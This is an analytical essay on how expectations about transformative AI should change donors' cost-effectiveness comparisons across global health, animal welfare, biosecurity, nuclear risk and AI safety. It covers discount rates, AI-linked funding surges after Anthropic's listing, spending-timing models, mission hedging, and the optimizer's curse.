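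The later years could also be much better or more numerous than today's figures suggest. If AI that goes well adds 40 years to the child's life, the average rises to 82.5 years, more than the original 60. A donor who counts this gain for bed nets has to count it for AI safety too, since preventing a takeover would give the same extra decades to everyone alive. Counting it only for bed nets would repeat the mistake of taking the two values from different scenarios.

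GiveWell discounts later increases in people's consumption but not averted deaths, according to an internal note on how to value future benefits (GiveWell 2020). A donor who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone would therefore need to adjust GiveWell's figures for that risk separately.

### Programmes that raise incomes

Treating children for intestinal worms costs very little, and GiveWell expects most of the benefit to come when the children grow up and earn more. The discount rate therefore matters far more than it would for a program with immediate benefits. GiveWell discounts future gains by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that a catastrophe, major economic change or other upheaval will prevent those gains.

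A 1.4% annual chance of upheaval adds up to about 25% over 20 years. In the worked example, the chance of transformative AI over the same period is 60%, or about 4.5% a year. If AI ended the benefits on arrival, replacing the 1.4% with 4.5% would raise GiveWell's overall discount rate from 4% to about 7%. That increase would be too large if AI took years to reach the villages where the treated children live.

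Reviewers have recommended much smaller changes. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively advised keeping the 1.4% because it is close to other estimates. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommended an overall rate of 4.3% but called the uncertainty enormous. A donor with short timelines has good reason to use different figures.

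SoGive, a research organisation that advises donors, analysed GiveWell's models and found that raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% makes the Against Malaria Foundation 4.8% less cost-effective and the deworming charities 17–19% less. Bed nets become slightly less cost-effective because GiveWell also counts the higher earnings of the children they protect. When Daniel Kokotajlo asked about short timelines, GiveWell replied that it didn't expect a 10% rate to change its list of top charities, but that steep discounting would make deworming look worse. Short timelines are therefore a strong reason to prefer bed nets to deworming, but a much weaker reason to give up on global health.

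AI could also change how much people need the extra income. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, a forum post about global health, argues that deworming and similar programmes look much less exciting if AI is about to cause extremely rapid growth. Mousa warns that AI could instead automate the remote work that poor countries sell abroad and encourage companies to move factories back to rich ones. Some families would then need help more than they do today. Few questions like these have good answers yet. Coefficient Giving has set aside $10–30 million for work on them, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

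### Farmed animals

Campaigns for farmed animals often persuade a company to change its suppliers. If such a campaign improves conditions for hens from year 3 to year 20, it keeps 11.6 of its 18 units, or 64%, under the worked example's probabilities. A law that takes ten years to come into force and then helps for another ten keeps 48%. Both figures assume that none of the benefit survives AI.

*The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* supports that assumption. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world radically strange, and that factory farming is unlikely to continue after transformative AI arrives. In the superintelligence scenario, a pledge about eggs would be irrelevant. An analysis of corporate campaigns in Poland by the charity Anima International estimated that the pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. A rough adjustment for AI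 cuts this to 9 years.

But factory farming could survive a large change in the economy. People may keep wanting cheap food from brands they know, and a restaurant chain that has replaced all its staff with machines would have no particular reason to abandon its rules on eggs. The claim that there is no middle ground also depends on a demanding definition of transformative AI. The world could pass Ord's threshold, a doubling of the rate of technological progress, and still have supermarkets and chicken farms for some time.

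Cheap alternatives to meat are the most likely way for AI to end factory farming without anyone deciding to end it. AI might find an efficient way to grow meat from cells, and investors could then build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. That would weaken the case for slow laboratory research on meat substitutes today. The case for work on public attitudes and regulation would weaken less, because people have been reluctant to eat cultivated meat and farming companies will use AI to defend their business. A very large price difference might overcome that reluctance, but nobody has been able to test this.

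AI could also entrench factory farming. The US government already buys surplus farm products, and a law permanently guaranteeing such purchases could keep farms running after most people had stopped eating meat. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI makes a campaign's results irrelevant (k = 0) and a 20% chance that factory farming expands and makes each year of results worth five times as much (k = 5). The average k is then 1, so a 20-year programme is again worth its full 20 units.

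In this calculation, a fairly small chance of entrenchment could offset a large chance of irrelevance. The result holds only if today's campaign still affects what happens after AI arrives, which is the hardest part to show. If AI-run companies ignore a pledge, it does nothing for their hens, however many they keep. Attempts to influence the future directly can also backfire. If developers trained AI systems to insist on particular standards for keeping hens, those systems might preserve a kind of farming that would otherwise have disappeared.

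The estimate for a quick campaign is fairly robust because we can count only its effects in the years before AI. The estimate for work aimed at shaping animals' lives after AI could be far higher, but it depends on a specific reason to think the effects will last.

### Biosecurity and nuclear war

AI could increase the value of preventing pandemics by making it easier for people to create dangerous viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

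If a project cuts the risk of such an epidemic by a tenth, and each epidemic kills 100,000 people, it saves 30 lives a year in expectation when the annual risk is 0.3% and 150 when it is 1.5%. AI would therefore make the project five times as valuable. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic, 20 times the figure assumed above, so the assumed size of the epidemic affects the project's value more than the change in probability does.

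A randomised trial gives less support to the fivefold increase. In the trial, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to AI models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed.

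The forecasters in this second survey had put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.3%, although o3 had already passed the virology test that was supposed to mean a risk of 1.5%. After they saw the trial's results, their median estimate fell to 0.2%. At a risk of 0.2%, the project that cuts the risk by a tenth saves 20 lives a year. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much newer models could help a trained biologist. Forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

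The value of a biosecurity project also depends on what other people do. In the earlier survey, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but only 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. A donor who helps bring in those measures could therefore do a great deal of good, but later projects would have much less risk left to reduce. Biosecurity also overlaps with AI safety, since some of the best protections are safeguards on AI models, so a donor should avoid crediting the same project to both.

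There is less evidence that AI makes preventing nuclear war more valuable. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage from AI might attack first, and a faster arms race would leave less time for diplomacy. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither comes with a numerical estimate comparable to the experts' epidemic forecasts. AI could also lower the risk by making surveillance and verification easier.

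In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI (he has since revised both slightly). If AI doubled the nuclear risk, the AI risk would still be 50 times as large. This comparison alone doesn't show where the next dollar should go, because one risk may cost much more to reduce than the other. The nuclear figure also excludes wars that would kill many millions of people without ending civilisation, which matter a great deal to a donor who counts only people alive today.

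Timing still limits the benefit for both causes. Rules on DNA orders could begin to reduce risk within a few years, while a new arms-control treaty might take a decade to negotiate. A treaty that came into force in year 10 would achieve nothing in the short scenario, however much AI had increased the danger by then.

### Estimates by cause

| Cause | When benefits arrive | Effect of AI | Evidence |
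|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | Mostly within 5 years; a saved life lasts decades | Shrinks the protection slightly; catastrophe removes the later years, while longer lives would add to them | Trials and survey data for the nets; forecasts for the later years |
| Deworming and schooling | Mostly after 10 years or more | Probably shrinks them a lot, unless AI leaves poor countries further behind | GiveWell's models for timing; little evidence on how AI affects poor countries |
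| Quick campaigns for farmed animals | Within a few years, for as long as pledges hold | Shrinks the later years | Reasonable for early benefits; guesswork about how long pledges last |
| Research on alternative proteins | After several years | Shrinks it if AI can do the research; work on public acceptance may keep its value | Mostly argument |
| Preventing AI from entrenching factory farming | Mostly after AI arrives | Could enlarge it greatly or make it irrelevant | Speculative |
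| Biosecurity | From a few years onwards | Probably enlarges it, until other safeguards reduce the risk | Expert forecasts of a fivefold rise in risk; one trial that found no significant help to novices |
| Preventing nuclear war | Every year in which the work lowers the risk; treaties take longer | May enlarge it | Plausible mechanisms, with no good estimate of their size |

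## Allowing for funding that rises and falls with AI

How much good the next dollar does depends on what other donors already fund, and many of AI safety's likely donors hold their wealth in AI companies. If AI advances quickly, their shares will probably rise and they can give more, so the next dollar does less good in the scenario where AI safety work looked most valuable. If investors lose faith in AI, the shares fall, budgets shrink, and each remaining dollar does more good.

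The link between AI progress and funding is loose, because a company can be overvalued while AI advances slowly, or lose its profits to cheaper competitors while AI advances quickly. But it was strong enough in 2026 to change how much large funders planned to give.

### How much giving depends on AI shares

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Early in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the same promise was worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The promise roughly tripled in value while the share pledged stayed at 80%.

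Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of charitable assets. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that spending 10% of those assets each year would come to about $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient itself would become.

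Much of this money may never reach a charity. The founders' promises are voluntary and can be withdrawn, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price is also unstable, and fell 26% in five days from an opening price of $111.50 to $82.78, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

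Some global health funding now depends on AI shares too. Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and it will give any shares it receives from them to a bed net charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient is doing this to keep its AI policy work independent of the companies it funds. The gift will produce no cash for some time, but a rise in AI valuations could eventually pay for nets as well as safety research.

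### How Coefficient Giving and GiveWell responded

In December 2025, GiveWell (2025) announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later, Coefficient raised the sum to $1 billion. According to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in future, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Much of that money depended on "extremely volatile assets", and Coefficient acknowledged that the money might never arrive. Coefficient didn't name the assets, but Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so AI shares are the obvious candidate.

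Coefficient gave AI progress as a secondary reason to spend sooner. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that global health needs fewer donations, so a fund with a fixed amount to spend should spend it sooner. Coefficient called the implications for its global health work "more nuanced" than this argument, and said that Berger and his colleague Otis Reid have different AI timelines.

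As a funder's budget grows, it funds weaker projects. GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. Early in 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it expected to allow about $90 million of extra grants that year, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient lowered its own threshold for global health from about 2,000 to 1,000 on a different scale. It will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, compared with an implied limit of about $50 under the old threshold. On GiveWell's scale, Coefficient's new threshold is roughly 4.5 times the benchmark. A funder with a lower threshold can do more good by moving money to the projects of a funder with a higher one, and this was Coefficient's most important reason for choosing GiveWell.

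Coefficient described the July increase as a one-off surge. But at the end of November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid attributed the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's long-standing wish to spend faster.

Coefficient's spending on AI grew even faster than its total budget. Its commitments to AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient said it was hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because a wave of new donations may be coming. Both become more likely when AI advances quickly.

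### The next dollar in each scenario

Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns can also apply to money. If the good done by total spending S is k × ln(S), where k is a constant, the next dollar adds k/S, which halves when spending doubles.

In the illustrative timelines table, AI safety work does 100, 20 and 2 units of good per dollar in the short, medium and long scenarios. Suppose those figures assume today's funding, and that funding in the short scenario turns out to be five times as high. The 100 then falls to 20, and AI safety's expected value is

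0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8.

Before adjusting for funding, AI safety was worth 28.8 and the school programme 20.2. The adjustment takes AI safety from 1.43 times as good as the programme to 0.63 times as good. Funding in the short scenario only has to reach about 1.75 times today's level for AI safety to lose its lead.

Dividing by five is a mistake if the 100 already allows for a crowded field. Cotton-Barratt's formula, for example, includes all the work a problem will receive before AI arrives, so an estimate made with it needs no second correction. A donor who uses someone else's estimate needs to know what level of funding it is based on.

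Dividing the overall estimate by the average growth in funding is also a mistake. Funding in this example grows by a factor of 1.8 on average (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1), which would reduce 28.8 to 16. The correct figure is lower because funding grows in the scenario where an extra dollar would otherwise be worth most.

The programme's funding may change as well. The table applies the same changes to both causes.

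| Funding compared with today | AI safety | Programme | AI safety ÷ programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.8 | 20.2 | 1.43 |
| Five times in the short scenario | 12.8 | 20.0 | 0.64 |
| Five times in the short scenario, half in the long one | 13.6 | 36.0 | 0.38 |

Funding growth in the short scenario barely lowers the programme's expected value, because the programme does so little good there. A funding collapse in the long scenario raises the programme's expected value far more than AI safety's, because the programme does more of its good there. In practice, funding for the two causes wouldn't change equally, because governments pay for most schools and much of global health. An extra billion dollars doubles spending in a field that has one billion, but adds only 1% in a field that has a hundred billion. The new donors will therefore change the value of the next dollar most in small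 fields, such as AI safety.

Real returns may fall more slowly than the formula implies. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. With logarithmic returns, that growth would have reduced its threshold from 8 to about 3.3, but the threshold fell only to 6. The comparison is rough because cuts in foreign aid had left good programmes without money and GiveWell had more researchers looking for opportunities. Coefficient also thinks returns fall more slowly for GiveWell's recommendations than for its own projects, partly because GiveWell has more funders besides Coefficient.

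### Limits on spending money quickly

Donors may promise five times as much money, but charities may not be able to spend it all before AI arrives. If total spending on AI safety in the short scenario could reach only 1.5 times today's level, the next dollar there would be worth about 67 units, and AI safety's expected value would be 22.1, slightly ahead of the programme. That figure applies only to a dollar that a charity can spend in time, because a dollar still unspent when AI arrives achieves nothing.

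Both Coefficient and GiveWell have had to grow to spend more. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its AI work and that there are more promising projects than people to run them. It now approves some grants much faster. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, it agreed to give $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. GiveWell (2026) raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year but directed only $427 million, and its research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years. By 30 November 2026, Coefficient had granted $373 million that year on GiveWell's recommendation, out of the $1 billion it had set aside. Some of the delay may be deliberate, since a careful grantmaker will hold money back until it finds something good enough to fund.

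Even a charity that hands out cash can't expand immediately. GiveDirectly sends money to poor households by mobile phone, so it has spent part of 2026 arranging a larger supply of phones.

A shortage of skilled workers changes the comparison for someone choosing a job. Suppose the good done rises with the logarithm of money and with the logarithm of the number of skilled workers. If money grows fivefold but the workforce grows by only half, an extra dollar does 20% as much good as it would today, and an extra worker does 67% as much. Someone who could either do safety research or earn money to donate to it should then lean towards the research. Grants that train researchers or pay for more grantmakers also lose less of their value than grants for projects that compete for the same staff.

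### Giving now or later

Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, reasoned that if the expected Anthropic money brings a lot of funding to the charities he supports next year, his own dollars are worth more this year.

For example, suppose a field receives $1 billion this year and $4 billion next year, and each year has its own set of opportunities with logarithmic returns. An extra dollar does four times as much good this year as it would next year, and a donor who invested it for a year could not expect to come close to quadrupling it. A funder who controlled the whole budget should therefore move $1.5 billion from next year to this year, so that each year gets $2.5 billion. Coefficient makes this argument for global health, where a child who needs a vaccine this year can't wait until next year for it to be funded.

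The argument for giving early is weaker if this year's grants and next year's add to the same stock of research. The later money then makes both less valuable, so giving early has no advantage by itself. Coefficient argues that money received today is still worth more to charities than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

Short timelines don't determine how a large global health funder should spend its money. Commenting on ScienceMon's post on giving timelines, Jackson Wagner says it "almost seems like parody" for a funder that expects transformative AI very soon to put everything into quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence that transformation. He directs this criticism at the largest funders and admires individuals who give to effective health charities.

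*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how quickly to spend money on AI safety. In the model, a single funder controls all the money and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research slowly becomes outdated, and influence fades and gets more expensive as others compete for it. As progress accumulates, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The model averages this chance over the possible dates for AGI.

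They concluded that funders should usually spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, when the actual rate was at most about 3%. The best average rate for 2022–2030 depended on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe:

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

If AGI is close, a funder may never get to use the money it saves. If AGI is distant and the problem is hard, the funder may do better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Following the best plan instead of spending a constant 4% a year improved the model's result by 39% with a median AGI date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a median of 2050 and a hard problem.

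The model also gives some support to logarithmic returns. Starting with $4 billion, its score is 0.317, which is roughly the chance of success after a discount for other catastrophes. Starting with $40 billion raises the score only to 0.668. Between $2 billion and $40 billion, each doubling adds 0.10 to 0.12, close to the constant gain that logarithmic returns would give. Below $2 billion, a doubling adds less because the early part of the curve is flatter.

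Most of the model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each but sometimes no more. The model leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that a funder's money grows smoothly, in proportion to what the funder already has. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business weeks after they published contradicted that assumption, since he held $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they had counted in the effective altruism movement. A windfall like Anthropic's fits the assumption just as poorly, although some early tests made them doubt that adding new donors would change the model's advice much.

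*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model, in which the best spending rate stays below 5% a year even when AGI is likely to arrive early. Its author admits that the model is wrong. In both models, spending should be faster when timelines are short, but the rates differ so much that neither model can justify a particular budget.

Accurate timelines may matter more than the exact spending formula. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the first model to study a funder that is nearly certain of medium timelines and then learns that short ones are right. The funder's new plan does 40% better than its old one would have. Correcting from short to medium timelines gains 20%.

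Both models also treat all donors as a single donor. A small donor can't set the field's spending rate, so their best choice depends on whether the large funders are spending too slowly or too quickly. If those funders are holding back money that charities could use well now, it makes sense for the small donor to give now. If they are already paying for everything worthwhile, saving or choosing another cause makes more sense.

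### Investing for the scenarios where money is most useful

A donor who does save must decide what to invest in. *When to diversify?* defines mission-correlated investing as investing to have more money when money is more valuable. Mission hedging is a version in which the donor buys shares that gain when the problem gets worse. For example, somebody worried about fast AI progress would buy shares in AI companies and, if those companies boom, give the profits to AI safety.

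Suppose a dollar in a broad share fund grows to $2 in every scenario. A dollar in AI shares grows to $5 in the short scenario and $1.25 in the other two, which is also $2 on average. The donor gives the money to AI safety, and charities can spend it before AI arrives. The good done per dollar invested depends on how much other donors give:

| Other funding for AI safety | Broad fund | AI shares |
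|---|---|---|
| Today's level in every scenario | 57.6 | 111 |
| Five times today's level in the short scenario | 25.6 | 31 |
| Ten times today's level in the short scenario | 21.6 | 21 |

Holding AI shares nearly doubles the good done if no other donor holds them. If AI also makes the other donors rich, the advantage mostly disappears, and it turns into a small loss once their giving grows by more than about nine times. A fortune made from AI shares already hedges the whole field, so another donor gains less by holding them too.

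A donor saving for the school programme has a reason to avoid AI shares altogether. At today's funding, investing in the broad fund would produce 40.4 units, compared with 26 from AI shares, because AI shares do best in the scenarios where the programme achieves the least.

Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, lists conditions under which mission hedging is the best strategy. Markets must be efficient, and the company must cause the harmful activity rather than just rise and fall with it. The company also mustn't protect itself too much against the same risks, or its shares won't gain much when the activity increases. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, the forum version, explains that money invested for one cause is less useful if the donor later decides that another matters more, so the strategy suits people who are confident about their cause.

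Someone who thinks the market underestimates AI has a separate reason to buy AI shares, because they expect a higher return. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* leaves that reason out and evaluates only the hedge. Under most of the assumptions it tests, hedging does worse than borrowing to invest more in the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return. A simple hedge would also track AI progress poorly, with a correlation of 0.3 at best, where 1 would be perfect.

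Concentrated investments are also more volatile, which slows their growth. A portfolio with an average yearly return of about 6.1% compounds at about 5% a year if the standard deviation of its yearly returns is 15%, but at about 1.6% if it is 30%. The hedge has to make up that difference by paying out when money is most useful. Even if AI advances as expected, this can fail because the donor may be unable to sell in time. For example, Anthropic employees who expected transformative AI in early 2027 would still have most of their shares locked up when it arrived.

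## Checking a very large multiplier

In the worked example, AI safety was 1.43 times as good as a school programme. Claims that it is thousands or millions of times as good as another cause usually depend on counting benefits to people who haven't been born yet.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the argument with a deliberately modest estimate of future lives. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, each for a century, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill also multiply a vast number of future lives by a small change in risk in *The case for strong longtermism*.

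The table below starts from the calculation by 80,000 Hours, in which cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million people alive today. It assumes that this reduction costs $2.4 billion and that the best health charities save a life for $3,000. The rows differ only in how they treat future people.

| Lives that count | Lives saved per percentage point | Multiplier over health charities |
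|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 80 million | 100 |
| Future people too, if extinction risk is 20% in every century | 500 million | About 600 |
| Future people too, if risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards | 80 billion | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, all secure once the present danger passes | 100 trillion | 125 million |

Every row uses the same guess for the cost of reducing the risk, so the increase from 100 to 125 million comes entirely from assumptions about what happens after the present danger passes.

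### If the risk never falls

The second row uses a model from *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. Suppose each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value, because humanity probably won't last long.

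Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, so eliminating all of this century's risk is worth one century of human existence whether that risk was 20% or 2%. Reducing it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century.

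If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is a twentieth of a 20% risk, so removing that point is worth 0.05v. With 10 billion lives in a century, that is the 500 million lives in the table. Thorstad concludes that somebody who thinks humanity faces a high risk in every century has less reason to expect astronomical value from reducing the risk now.

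For humanity to have an even chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the average risk would have to be as low as about 1 in 14 million per century. According to a forum *Summary* of another of his papers, Thorstad argues more broadly that leading calculations leave out parameters like this and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

The result is fairly robust to more optimistic assumptions. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. With no growth, a 10% cut in the risk of every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century.

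### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which technology has made people able to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it. If they survive, the risk will drop and stay low. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the astronomical value. When the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth S, most of the value of cutting this century's risk comes from

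f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The value falls quickly as N rises because humanity has to survive every remaining dangerous century to reach the safe ones. The next table gives the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

| Length of dangerous period | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
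|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A large value therefore requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds none strong enough. Humanity may become wiser and more united, but several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting one of them with the rest of the world would multiply the number of people whose safety it cares about by at most 20. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but the danger in that model comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids. However, Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in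 6 for all existential risks, and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is probably the most important reason for a donor considering AI safety. Suppose the risk stays at 20% a century unless AI makes the world safe, in which case it falls to 0.1% from the next century onwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1 centuries if the risk stays high and 20 centuries if AI makes the world safe. If AI has a 10% chance of making the world safe, the average is 2.1 centuries, and about 96% of that comes from the scenario in which it does.

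The very large multiplier assumes that AI will be dangerous enough for safety work to matter, and then capable enough to protect people from everything else. A sceptic who halves the probability of each cuts the multiplier to roughly a quarter. Both probabilities may also vary with the date AI arrives and the speed of takeoff, so a donor should estimate them within each scenario.

Even if relying on a single powerful entity reduced extinction risk to almost nothing, it could also make each later century much worse. Taylor and MacAskill count control by a very small group among the failures that would lower the value of a future without an AI takeover.

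### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

A donor who ignores the far future can still end up with an inflated multiplier by choosing the option with the highest estimate. Suppose three projects are all worth zero. An evaluator estimates the value of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the highest. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 on average.

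Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it leads to disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than they first reported. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, according to a later correction (Smith and Winkler 2007). The evaluator picks the best of the three projects 73% of the time in that case, so choosing the project with the highest estimate can still be sensible, but it is a mistake to take that estimate at face value.

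Comparing more options makes the problem worse. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment with 30 options is about twice the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. Errors in comparing causes can easily be as large as a factor of ten. If 30 equally good causes were estimated with errors of that size, the apparent winner would typically look about 100 times as good as it was.

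The effect also favours the options people know least about. A bed net programme with years of trials behind it is unlikely to look 100 times better than it is, but a new kind of AI research could. A donor who searches many fields for the largest multiplier will tend to find the estimates with the largest errors.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the evaluator would have believed before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate is, the closer the combined answer should stay to the prior.

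Suppose the estimate is x and its error has standard deviation e. The prior is centred on m with spread s. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the combined answer is

(s² × x + e² × m)/(s² + e²).

Multipliers are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where 1 becomes 0, 10 becomes 1 and 1,000 becomes 3. A multiplier has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. An estimate that AI safety is 1,000 times as good as a comparator, with an error of one order of magnitude, has x = 3 and e = 1. A prior centred on a multiplier of 1 has m = 0. If the prior's spread is half an order of magnitude, the adjusted estimate is 0.25 × 3/1.25 = 0.6, or a multiplier of about 4.

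| Spread of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Weight on the estimate | Median multiplier | Mean multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 119 |
| 2 | 80% | 251 | About 2,100 |

The mean is higher than the median because it includes a small chance that the multiplier is enormous. A risk-neutral donor should use the mean, as long as the comparator does the same amount of good in every scenario. Otherwise, the donor is averaging ratios again. With the widest prior, the mean is higher than the original estimate because that prior already allowed for multipliers of 10,000 or more.

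With the narrowest prior, better evidence that halves the error to half an order of magnitude raises the median from 4 to 32. Without it, the estimate would have to reach 10 billion for the median to reach 100.

### Karnofsky's case for scepticism

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for this kind of adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors multiplying several rough guesses together and giving wherever the product was largest. In one of his examples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending the same $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If the person took that guess literally, they would let the child drown and keep the suit's value for research.

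Karnofsky also compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten average reviews, at 3.66 each, to every beer's score. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

To be cautious, some donors assume a rough estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and multiply it by 0.0001. Karnofsky thinks even this can be far too generous. In his model, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an action's value is estimated at X with a standard error of X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim counts for less. Dario Amodei worked out the underlying mathematics for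 GiveWell.

That last result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stays at one order of magnitude, a larger claim still leads to a larger estimate under a lognormal prior. For example, if the prior has a spread of half an order of magnitude, a claimed multiplier of 1,000 shrinks to a median of 4, and a claim of one million shrinks to 16.

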